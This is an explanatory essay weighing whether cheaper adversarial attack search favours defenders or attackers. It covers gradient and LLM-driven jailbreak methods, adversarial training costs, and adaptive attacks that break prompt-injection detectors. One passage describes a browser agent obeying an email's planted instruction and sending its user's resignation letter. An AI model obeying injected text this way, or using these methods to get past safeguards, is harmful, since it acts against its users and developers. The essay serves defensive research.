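# Do cheaper adversarial attacks help defenders more than attackers?

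## What attack search is and why both sides pay for it

An adversarial attack is an input chosen deliberately to make an AI model fail. Such inputs rarely turn up by accident, so finding one takes a computational search that tries candidate inputs, measures how close each one comes to making the model fail, and uses the results to choose the next candidates. Attackers run this search to get outputs that the model's developer wants to prevent. Developers run it too, because they can only repair failures they know about, and because the most direct way to make a model resist attacks is to train it on them. Attack search has become far cheaper since 2014, and it is not obvious who benefits. Some think defenders gain more, some think attackers do, and others think the cost of search was never what held attackers back.

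### Three attacks

In the standard illustration, an image classifier labels a photograph "panda", then labels it "gibbon" once a faint pattern is added. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy computed the pattern in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture. The pattern shifts the pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, and people cannot see it. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

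Language models, the systems behind chatbots, read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets the model to help anyway. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, added a short string of tokens that looks like gibberish to an otherwise unchanged harmful request. Models that refused the original request often answered the longer one.

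The victim of a prompt injection is the user. The attacker places text in an email, web page or other untrusted input, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case involving an agent that operates a web browser for the user. An email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI's own automated attacker had found this exploit, and the company used it to harden the agent. Using software to find attacks so that developers can fix the vulnerabilities is called automated red-teaming.

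### Access, adaptation and success rates

The power of an attack search depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and compute gradients. A gradient gives, for each number in the input, how fast the model's error would grow if that number rose slightly. The search uses this to decide how to change the input. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access into interfaces that return a probability for each possible token and those that return only finished text. A developer always has white-box access to its own model. OpenAI counts this as an advantage over outsiders, and its internal attacker also sees the agent's reasoning traces, which the company withholds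 from users.

White-box access also makes embedding attacks possible. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. An embedding attack changes those numbers directly, which requires control of the running model. A text attack consists of ordinary tokens, so anyone can send it to a deployed chatbot. Embedding attacks are much faster to find than text attacks, and whether training on them protects against text attacks is one of the main points in dispute.

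Attacks also differ in how closely they are tailored to a particular defence. A static attack is fixed in advance, often copied from a public collection, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the defence it targets. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. For example, Prompt Sandwiching defends against prompt injection by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates against it as low as 1% for static attacks on a benchmark of agent tasks, and above 95% for an adaptive search.

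Those percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack works. Most attackers can try more than once, so researchers also use ASR@k, which counts a case as broken if any of k attempts works. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of succeeding, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Repeating an attack raises the chance of at least one success without making any single attempt more likely to work. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 1\%$, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes the same calculation for 392 attempts and gets 98%.

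Real models show something similar. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2, an open model from 2023. None succeeded with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request, their evaluator, itself a language model, counted half of the requests as successful. That may be an overestimate, because more responses give the evaluator more chances to wrongly flag one as harmful. The choice of evaluator can matter even more than the number of attempts. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Hmong had an attack success rate of 96.0% when any response without a refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% when the evaluator checked whether the response gave a specific and convincing answer. Success rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same evaluator and number of attempts.

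### How the search works

The simplest search takes a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the change. The attack takes one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient. With a larger $\varepsilon$ than in the panda picture, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images in a standard set of handwritten digits.

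A single step follows the gradient in a straight line, but the loss surface curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step takes the input outside the range of permitted changes, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different places with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence came from two small image datasets with tight limits on each pixel, a much more orderly space than language.

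Text is harder to attack because a token can't be changed slightly. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, searches for a suffix to attach to the harmful request. Its loss is low when the model is likely to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". In each round, GCG uses gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens for every position in the suffix. It then draws a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and keeps the best. A typical run for a 20-token suffix has 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or about 256,000 evaluations of the model.

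Other searches need no gradients. PAIR, from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge model decides whether the response is a jailbreak. If it is not, the attacking model receives the prompt, the response and the verdict, and writes a new version. PAIR stops after at most 90 queries. Against Vicuna, an open model, it succeeded on 88% of test requests with an average of 10 queries per success, while GCG succeeded on 56%. One jailbreak of Vicuna took about half a minute and cost less than three cents. PAIR never succeeded against Claude 2. Query counts also make PAIR look slightly more efficient than it is, since they leave out the computation used by the attacking model and the judge.

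PAIR's attacker improves only within one conversation, because its weights never change. Reinforcement learning improves the attacker itself by adjusting its weights so that it repeats whatever earned a reward. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small language model this way to write prompt injections. Almost every early attempt fails, and the model can't learn when all attempts earn zero. They therefore added a second model that compares each new attempt with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work, so that a near miss earns more than a hopeless try. With black-box access and at most 260 queries per task, the attacker reached an ASR of 58% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with about 24% for the best hand-written template. On GPT-5 nano it reached 11%, compared with under 2% for any template.

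### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training puts a search of this kind inside the training of the model. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

In the formula, $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that shift no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum is the worst loss any permitted change can cause for one example. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over examples $(x,y)$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimum means finding the weights $\theta$ that make the average as small as possible. If the worst-case loss were close to zero everywhere, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ could fool the model, but changes outside $\mathcal{S}$ still might.

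Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network, so the defender uses the best attack that a search finds. This search is the inner loop, and it runs for every training example before the weights change. A weak search underestimates the worst case. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recounts that models trained only on one-step attacks resist those attacks but still fail against PGD, which is why defenders use more steps. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) points out that the loss is only a stand-in for actual mistakes, so even a stronger search may find a change that raises the loss a great deal but leaves the model's answer correct.

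Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass per example to update the weights, and each PGD step needs another that takes about as much compute. With $K$ attack steps, training therefore takes roughly $K+1$ times as much compute, and attack search accounts for $K/(K+1)$ of the total, or about 91% for $K=10$. Measured times are close to this estimate. Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training of an image classifier and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD, which is 6.9 times as long, compared with the estimated 8. *Fast is better than free* (2020) uses the rounder figure of $K$ times, and *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2026) likewise puts ten-step training at around ten times the compute of ordinary training. The 2026 paper also estimates that testing a model with an attack of 20 to 100 steps takes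 40 to 200 times as much compute as running the model once.

Using GCG in the inner loop of adversarial training is impractical because a full run would take about 256,000 evaluations for a single training example, while ten-step PGD needs ten gradients. Defenders of language models therefore have a strong reason to look for an attack that needs less compute, even if it is a poorer imitation of what attackers do.

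### Four ways to make search cheaper

One way to reduce the compute an attack needs is to take fewer steps, as FGSM does compared with PGD, or PAIR compared with GCG. Fewer steps usually mean weaker attacks. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) ran embedding attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Ten-step PGD succeeded on 35.6% of the prompts and FGSM on only 12.6%, but FGSM produced 0.65 successful attacks per second and PGD 0.18. A defender who needs many training examples may therefore prefer FGSM, while an attacker with one particular request in mind would prefer PGD for its higher success rate.

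Another way is to reduce the computation each step needs. Ciosek and colleagues skip the backward pass and predict the gradient from the model's internal state with a simple linear formula. On the same model, this raised FGSM's output to 4.11 successful attacks per second but cut its ASR to 6.8%. The formula must first be fitted to the model, and in one of their experiments it took 1,280 to 2,113 attacks to make up for that work, so the method helps people who attack one model thousands of times. Hou and colleagues save computation by reusing results from layers of the network that barely change between steps. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains its attacker against a safety classifier that takes less computation to run than the target model, in the hope that attacks that work on the classifier will also work on the target.

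Reusing attacks spreads the cost of one search over many attempts. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models for many harmful requests at once, then tried them on commercial models whose internals they could not see. The suffixes worked on up to 84% of requests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on 2.1% for Claude. Where such a transfer succeeds, the next attacker spends almost nothing. Defenders can also reuse attacks as test cases and training data, although they learn little about adaptive attacks from a fixed set of old ones.

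The remaining way is cheaper computation, through better chips or lower prices, with the search method unchanged. This also makes the ordinary part of training cheaper, and it requires no special access to the model.

### What it means for one side to gain more

Almost any of these savings helps both sides, so a useful comparison holds each side's budget fixed. When the price of search falls, both sides get more search for the same money. The defender has gained more if the attack success rate ends up lower than it was before the price drop, and the attacker has gained more if it ends up higher. The test cases, the evaluator, the attacker's access and the model's utility (how well it does its ordinary tasks) must also stay the same. Utility matters here because a model that refuses everything is easy to defend.

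If a defender trains with ten attack steps per example, and each step costs the same as the weight update, each example costs 11 units, ten for search and one for the update. If the price of search then falls tenfold, the same 11 units pay for 100 attack steps on one example, or for 5.5 times as many examples with ten steps each. The attacker spends everything on search, so the same budget pays for ten times as many steps.

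Whether cheaper attacks favor the attacker or the defender depends on how much harder the defender's extra search makes the attacker's job. Suppose the compute an attacker needs for a fixed success rate grows as the defender's training compute raised to the power $s$, called the scaling slope because it is the slope of the line on logarithmic axes. If more efficient search raises both sides' effective compute tenfold, the attacker needs $10^s$ times as much as before. At $s=1$, this matches the attacker's tenfold increase, so neither side gains. At $s=0.5$, the attacker needs only about 3.2 times as much and gains, while at $s=1.5$ the requirement grows about 32-fold and the defender gains. This calculation assumes that both sides use the efficiency gain to search more and that a shortage of compute was limiting the attacker. The second assumption is doubtful for attackers who can already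 jailbreak a model for three cents.

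## The case that defenders gain more

Developers have argued since at least 2022 that attack search is worth more to them than to outsiders. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), an early demonstration of automated red-teaming, lists four advantages a company's own testers have over outside attackers. The testers can run as many attacks as their computers allow, whereas online services limit how many queries an outsider can send. They have the model and its training data, which makes white-box methods "disproportionately useful to internal red teams". They know more about the product than the company publishes, although secrecy may not protect it much. They can also start work before any attacker has access to the model, which may matter most.

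OpenAI makes a similar argument for its browser agent. Its automated attacker drafts a prompt injection, sends it to a simulator, receives a full record of how the agent reasoned and acted, and revises the draft several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the next version of the agent on the attacks that worked. The company hopes repeating this cycle will keep it ahead of outside attackers and make attacks steadily more expensive. It does not expect to ever solve prompt injection completely.

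OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort, in which the company trained an automated attacker with as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs (post-training turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant). Its reason was that human testers can't write attacks in the volume and variety that adversarial training requires. OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6 Sol. On a benchmark of especially hard prompt injections, that model failed about one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The two models probably differ in other ways too, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from training with the attacker.

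According to this argument, defenders save more than attackers when searching for adversarial inputs takes less compute, because defenders search more. A developer runs a search on every training example and again in every test, while an attacker searches only against the targets they choose.

### What each side pays for

The difference in volume is large. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trained a language model against prompt injection on 19,157 examples and made 240 attempts to find a strong attack on each, or about 4.6 million attempts. In testing, they allowed the attacker up to 800 attempts per task. They report that 800 attempts on each of 80 tasks cost less than $200 with inexpensive attacker and judge models, which is at most about 0.3 cents per attempt. The table applies that price to both sides, but this is only illustrative because the researchers used different models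 to generate the training attacks.

| Who pays, and for what | Attempts | Cost at $200 per 64,000 attempts | Saving if the price falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender: 19,157 training examples, 240 attempts each | 4,597,680 | $14,368 | $12,931 |
| Defender: one test on 1,024 cases, 800 attempts each | 819,200 | $2,560 | $2,304 |
| Attacker: one task, 800 attempts | 800 | $2.50 | $2.25 |

The training search costs as much as 800 attempts by each of 5,747 attackers, whatever the price of an attempt. A tenfold price cut saves each attacker about a few dollars, but it might decide whether the developer can afford adversarial training for a second model.

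Three things weaken the comparison. The attacker does more than three times as much searching per target as the defender did per training example. A popular model also faces many attackers, who together may spend more than its developer, although one round of training protects against all of them to some extent. Developers can also save the attacks from one training run and reuse them on another model, as Chen, Peng and colleagues did. Reuse lowers the defender's costs, but it also means the defender saves less when attacks get cheaper.

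### Why a larger saving may not mean a larger gain

The table measures savings in dollars, but saving money doesn't by itself make a model harder to attack. If the developer keeps the money, the model is as robust as before, while an attacker who still spends $2.50 now gets 8,000 attempts. If the developer instead spends the whole saving on search, each training example gets 2,400 attempts. Both sides now search ten times as much, and which side gains depends on the scaling slope.

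The argument is stronger when attacks previously took too much compute for defenders to use in training. An attacker who wants one jailbreak can do a full run of GCG, but a developer can't do one for every training example. If the compute required falls far enough, the developer can start adversarial training, while the attacker can only do more of what was already possible. Defenders may well gain more in that situation, provided that a model trained on low-compute attacks also resists high-compute ones. Researchers have tested that condition on image classifiers since the first adversarial training experiments.

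### Free adversarial training

In 2019 most laboratories could not afford adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Shafahi and colleagues mention two groups that had done it, one with 53 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) and the other with 128. The method Shafahi's team developed, free adversarial training, took two days on four GPUs.

It saves compute by using each backward pass twice. The pass that gives the gradient for updating the weights $\theta$ can also give the gradient with respect to the input image, which is the one an attack needs, for almost no extra work. Free training therefore updates the weights and the adversarial change $\delta$ together:

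$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\tau\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight update, and "clip" keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The training program computes both gradients before it changes anything.

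One pass gives only one attack step, which makes a weak attack. Shafahi and colleagues therefore train on the same batch of images $m$ times in a row, improving $\delta$ each time. They divide the number of passes through the dataset by $m$ to keep the total compute constant. Each new batch starts with the $\delta$ left over from the previous one.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Ordinary training gave 95.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under a 20-step PGD attack. Training on seven-step PGD attacks raised robust accuracy to 45.8% but took 5,418 minutes. Free training with $m=8$ reached 46.8% in 785 minutes, only five minutes longer than ordinary training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 86.0%, slightly below the 87.3%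 from PGD training. With $m=2$, robust accuracy was only 33.9%, while $m=10$ lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 83.9% without improving robustness further. On ImageNet, the two-day run produced a classifier with 40% accuracy under PGD attacks.

This method helps only the defender, whereas most ways of reducing the computation needed for search help both sides. It reuses a backward pass that the defender needs anyway to update the weights, so the defender's attack steps take almost no extra computation. Someone attacking a finished model doesn't update its weights, so they have no such pass to reuse and still need the full computation for every gradient.

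### Single-step training with a random start

A year later, *Fast is better than free* went back to FGSM, the one-step attack that researchers had dismissed as too weak to train on. The main change was to start from a random point within the permitted range instead of from the original image:

$$\delta_0\sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon),\qquad \delta=\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_0,y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big).$$

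The step size $\alpha$ worked best at $1.25\,\varepsilon$. Each weight update takes two backward passes, one for the attack and one for the weights, so a pass through the data takes about twice as much compute as in ordinary training. The method still takes less total time than free training because it needs far fewer passes through the data.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, single-step training without the random start gave 0.00% robust accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. The random start raised it to 44.0%, and the slightly larger step to 46.1%, after 12 minutes of training. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 2/255, single-step training took 12.1 hours and reached 43.4%. Free training took 52.2 hours to reach 43.3%, although it was more accurate on unaltered images (64.4% compared with 60.9%).

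A model can seem robust because the attack on it was too weak. To rule this out, the researchers also trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, one on single-step attacks and the other on PGD. They then used formal verification to calculate the exact share of test images that each network would classify correctly under every permitted change. For changes of up to 0.1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), the share was 96.8% with single-step training and 96.7% with PGD training. The calculation was too slow for larger changes or larger datasets, so the evidence on photographs still comes from attacks.

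Most of the reported speed-up in adversarial training came from general training techniques rather than from a faster attack. The original PGD method took 4,966 minutes to train a CIFAR-10 classifier, while single-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes, about 780 times as fast. But the single-step run also used lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. With those two techniques, seven-step PGD training reached the same 45% in 17.5 minutes. The techniques therefore account for a speed-up of about 280 times, and the single-step attack for a further 2.8 times.

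More search during training still improved robustness somewhat. In a longer run with the same general techniques, seven-step PGD training reached a robust accuracy of 50.7% in 69 minutes, compared with 46.1% in 12 minutes for the single-step method. A defender would choose the single-step method if training time mattered most and PGD if robustness did.

The researchers concluded that defenders can train with weak attacks, although they still need strong ones for testing. This supports the case that defenders gain more, because attackers need attacks that succeed and gain nothing from learning that weak ones make good training data. But the finding reduces only the computation defenders need for training. A reliable test still requires many steps and several restarts.

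### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on weak attacks can also fail suddenly. A fairly robust classifier can lose all its robustness to PGD within a couple of passes through the data while still resisting the single-step attack it trains on, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting. This failure does not show up in accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 classifier that scored 0.00% without a random start still labelled 85.2% of unaltered images correctly.

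The likely cause is a lack of variety in the attacks. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image changes each pixel by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, or leaves it alone if its gradient is zero. The model can learn to resist those changes while remaining vulnerable to intermediate ones. PGD attacks on a collapsed model produced more of these intermediate changes than attacks on a model that had trained successfully. A random start adds intermediate changes to training, but too large a step pushes them back to the edge of the permitted range. With a step of $2\varepsilon$, robust accuracy fell to 0.00% despite the random start.

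*Fast is better than free* proposes a safeguard that takes little compute. At the end of each pass through the data, the defender runs a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stops training if robust accuracy has dropped sharply. This recovered robust accuracy of 38.9% for the version with no random start and 40.4% for the version with too large a step. However, both models had trained for less time and classified only about 71% of unaltered images correctly. The check has to use a stronger attack than training does, because a defender who tested the model only with the training attack would not notice the drop.

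Researchers have since proposed many other remedies. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty adversarial training methods, most of them designed to be fast. N-FGSM draws the random start from a range wider than $\varepsilon$. GradAlign penalises the model when gradients at neighbouring points differ, so that a single step remains a good guide to the loss nearby. NuAT penalises large changes in output when the input changes, and LIET removes information about the correct label during training.

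Earlier comparisons mixed different networks, training schedules and datasets. Pan and Yao trained every method on the same network for each dataset, with 100 passes through the data, no extra data and three random seeds. The table shows some of their results. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, and ± gives the standard deviation across the three runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller, lower-resolution version of ImageNet. The PGD training results are for its stronger version, which averages the weights over the course of training.

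| Training method | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 time (minutes) | Tiny-ImageNet robust accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 | 19.8% ± 0.2 | 476 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 | 16.3% ± 0.7 | 135 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 | 18.8% ± 0.1 | 136 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 | 17.9% ± 0.2 | 599 |
| NuAT | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 49 | 10.2% ± 0.4 | 255 |
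| LIET | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 | 19.9% ± 0.1 | 191 |

LIET comes close to PGD training on CIFAR-10 and matches it on Tiny-ImageNet, while taking about 40% as long. Other methods are less dependable. NuAT does almost as well as PGD on CIFAR-10 but only about half as well on Tiny-ImageNet. GradAlign takes longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet and gives less robustness. ELLE averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, so a defender could get a robust model or a nearly defenceless one depending on the random seed. No method was best on every measure, and the most robust ones were often less accurate on unaltered images.

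For image classifiers, faster search has mostly let defenders reach the same robustness with less computation. The best fast methods give at most slightly more robustness than PGD training, and every model in the table misclassifies about half or more of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. The benchmark doesn't test what would happen if defenders spent the saved time on further training, because every method had the same number of passes. Faster search made the clearest difference on the full ImageNet dataset, where it let laboratories do adversarial training that they could not have afforded before.

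### Gradient prediction

Free and single-step training reduce the number of backward passes, but a gradient-based attack still needs at least one. Ciosek and colleagues remove it. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Their method takes the hidden state $h(x)$ from a middle layer and predicts the gradient from it with a linear formula:

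$$\nabla_x S(x,t)\approx A\,h(x)+b,\qquad x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(A\,h(x)+b\big).$$

In this embedding attack, $x$ is the prompt's embeddings and $S$ is a score for how strongly the model favours a target output $t$. The method has to learn the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. The attack is FGSM with a predicted gradient in place of the real one. It skips the backward pass and can also stop the forward pass at the chosen layer, since it doesn't use the later ones.

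To learn $A$ and $b$, Ciosek and colleagues first compute real gradients for a small set of prompts. They then take several FGSM steps from each prompt and record the hidden state and gradient after every step, so that they can fit the formula to altered prompts as well as original ones. They rescale each token's gradient to the same length, because the direction matters more than the size, and fit the formula with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages extreme coefficients. They can calculate the best $A$ and $b$ directly, without training another neural network.

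There is a theoretical reason to expect a linear formula to work. In an idealised network with infinitely wide layers, the hidden state $H$ and the gradient $G$ follow a joint normal distribution. When two quantities do so, the best estimate of one from the other is always linear:

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid H]=\mu_G+\Sigma_{GH}\Sigma_{HH}^{-1}(H-\mu_H).$$

Here $\mu_G$ and $\mu_H$ are the averages of the two quantities, $\Sigma_{GH}$ describes how they vary together, and $\Sigma_{HH}$ describes how the hidden state varies on its own. Under some further conditions, the same coefficients apply to every input. Real language models don't meet these assumptions exactly, and the predictions are rough. On Qwen2.5-3B, another small open model, the formula predicted the correct sign for about 61% of the gradient's components on one benchmark, compared with about 50% for guessing. That can be enough for an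 attack, because many small changes in roughly the right direction add up.

On Qwen3-4B, FGSM made 5.1 attempts per second with real gradients and 60.5 with predicted gradients. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell by nearly half, but successful attacks per second still rose about sixfold. These rates exclude the time spent on the initial fitting.

Predicted gradients work much worse for stronger attacks. Ten-step PGD on the same model succeeded on 35.6% of prompts with real gradients but only 3.9% with predicted ones, probably because the errors build up from step to step. The results also depend on the test set. On 50 prompts from a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, none of the embedding attacks with predicted gradients succeeded against Qwen3-4B or Llama 2. On Qwen2.5-3B, using predicted gradients lowered the success rate of FGSM from 22% to 4% but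 raised that of FGM from 8% to 22%. FGM is a variant of FGSM that steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign.

Ciosek and colleagues also used the method to speed up GCG. Inaccurate predictions do less harm there because GCG uses gradients only to shortlist tokens. With predicted gradients, its success rates stayed about the same or rose slightly, and wherever GCG worked at all, it produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second. The gain is smaller than for embedding attacks because GCG still has to run the model on every candidate.

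### Who can make use of gradient prediction

The time spent on fitting determines who benefits. If fitting takes $T$ seconds and each attack takes $t_{\text{real}}$ seconds with a real gradient and $t_{\text{pred}}$ seconds with a predicted one, the method breaks even after

$$N=\frac{T}{t_{\text{real}}-t_{\text{pred}}}$$

attacked examples. Ciosek and colleagues worked this out for FGM attacks on Qwen2.5-3B. Fitting took between 159 and 260 seconds, depending on the prompts, and the break-even point was between 1,280 and 2,113 examples. An attacker who made 800 such attacks and then stopped would have lost time, whereas a developer who attacked all 19,157 training examples from the earlier calculation would come out well ahead.

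That comparison overstates the developer's gain, because the formula applies to only one model, one layer, one attack objective and one kind of prompt. Ciosek and colleagues warn that changing the model may require refitting the formula, and adversarial training changes the weights after every batch. At the measured break-even points, a developer who attacked each of the 19,157 examples once could refit the formula roughly 9 to 15 times before fitting used up all the time saved. It is unclear whether that would be often enough, since the experiments used only models with fixed weights. The method is better suited to testing a finished model on thousands of prompts.

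The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it directly to a closed commercial model, but they can use it on an open one. All three models in the experiments are free to download, so an attacker could fit the same formula a developer would and share the results. The embedding attacks would be of little use against a deployed chatbot, but the faster version of GCG produces text, and GCG suffixes sometimes transfer to commercial models. Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that their method may help with authorised testing but can also reduce the compute needed to search for harmful outputs or get around safeguards.

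## The case that attackers gain more

A developer can attack its own model millions of times before release, but attackers can then study the finished system, choose methods that suit it and keep trying until one attempt works. The developer has to prepare for every input in advance, because an attacker needs only one that it missed. People who think cheaper attacks help attackers more argue that this advantage outweighs the developer's larger number of attempts.

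### Moving second

Suppose a developer can deploy only one of two defences. Defence A stops attack 1 but not attack 2, and defence B does the opposite. If the developer chooses first, the attacker picks the attack that gets through. If the attacker had to choose first, the developer could always block the attack. In general, moving second is never a disadvantage:

$$\max_{a}\,\min_{\theta}\,L(\theta,a)\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\,\max_{a}\,L(\theta,a).$$

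Here $L(\theta,a)$ is the attacker's success rate when a model with weights $\theta$ faces attack $a$. The attacker commits first on the left-hand side, and the developer commits first on the right. Developers use adversarial training to make the right-hand side small, which accounts for an attacker who moves second. A test on static attacks is closer to the left-hand side, because the developer can know the attacks before building the defence. A defence can therefore do very well on a static test and still fail against an adaptive attack.

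Timing also affects who benefits when searching for attacks gets cheaper. If the price falls before the developer trains a model, both sides can search more. If it falls just after release, attackers can search more immediately, but the model doesn't change until the developer retrains it.

The developer also has to cover every input, which makes defense even harder. If a model has 50 separate weaknesses and the developer has an independent 95% chance of finding and fixing each one, the chance of fixing them all is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, and on average 2.5 remain. If more search raises the chance for each weakness to 99%, the chance of fixing them all rises to about 60%. More search can therefore help the developer a great deal if the number of weaknesses is limited, but much less if there are always more to find.

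### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Published defences have often failed as soon as someone designed an attack for them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences for image classifiers that had appeared at leading conferences. The defences' developers had tried to test them against such adaptive attacks, but the tests were incomplete. Carlini (2024) describes breaking an image defence and then two successive repairs, each time by changing one line of code.

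In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues did the same for language models. They tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They ran the usual cycle of proposing, scoring and revising candidate inputs in four ways:

- The gradient-based attack was GCG.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a model had five tries per session to improve its prompt, and its weights changed according to its scores.
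- In the search attack, one language model rewrote promising earlier attempts and another rated the results from 1 to 10.
- The human attack was an online competition in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows seven of the defences, all tested using the search attack for prompt injection against agents. The attacker could make up to 800 queries per task. A detector is a separate model that tries to recognise injections and block them.

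| Defence | How it works | Static ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
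| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than Gemini, and static attacks never succeeded against it. But the search attack succeeded on 75% of tasks when GPT-5 Mini had no added defence.

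The other five defences did no better. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and the search attack succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, compared with 5% for static attacks. RPO adds an optimised safety prompt, and attacks on it succeeded 98% of the time. Data Sentinel checks whether an input distracts a model from repeating a secret word. The attacker got past this check and got the model to do a different task, which it did about as accurately as it would have with no defence.

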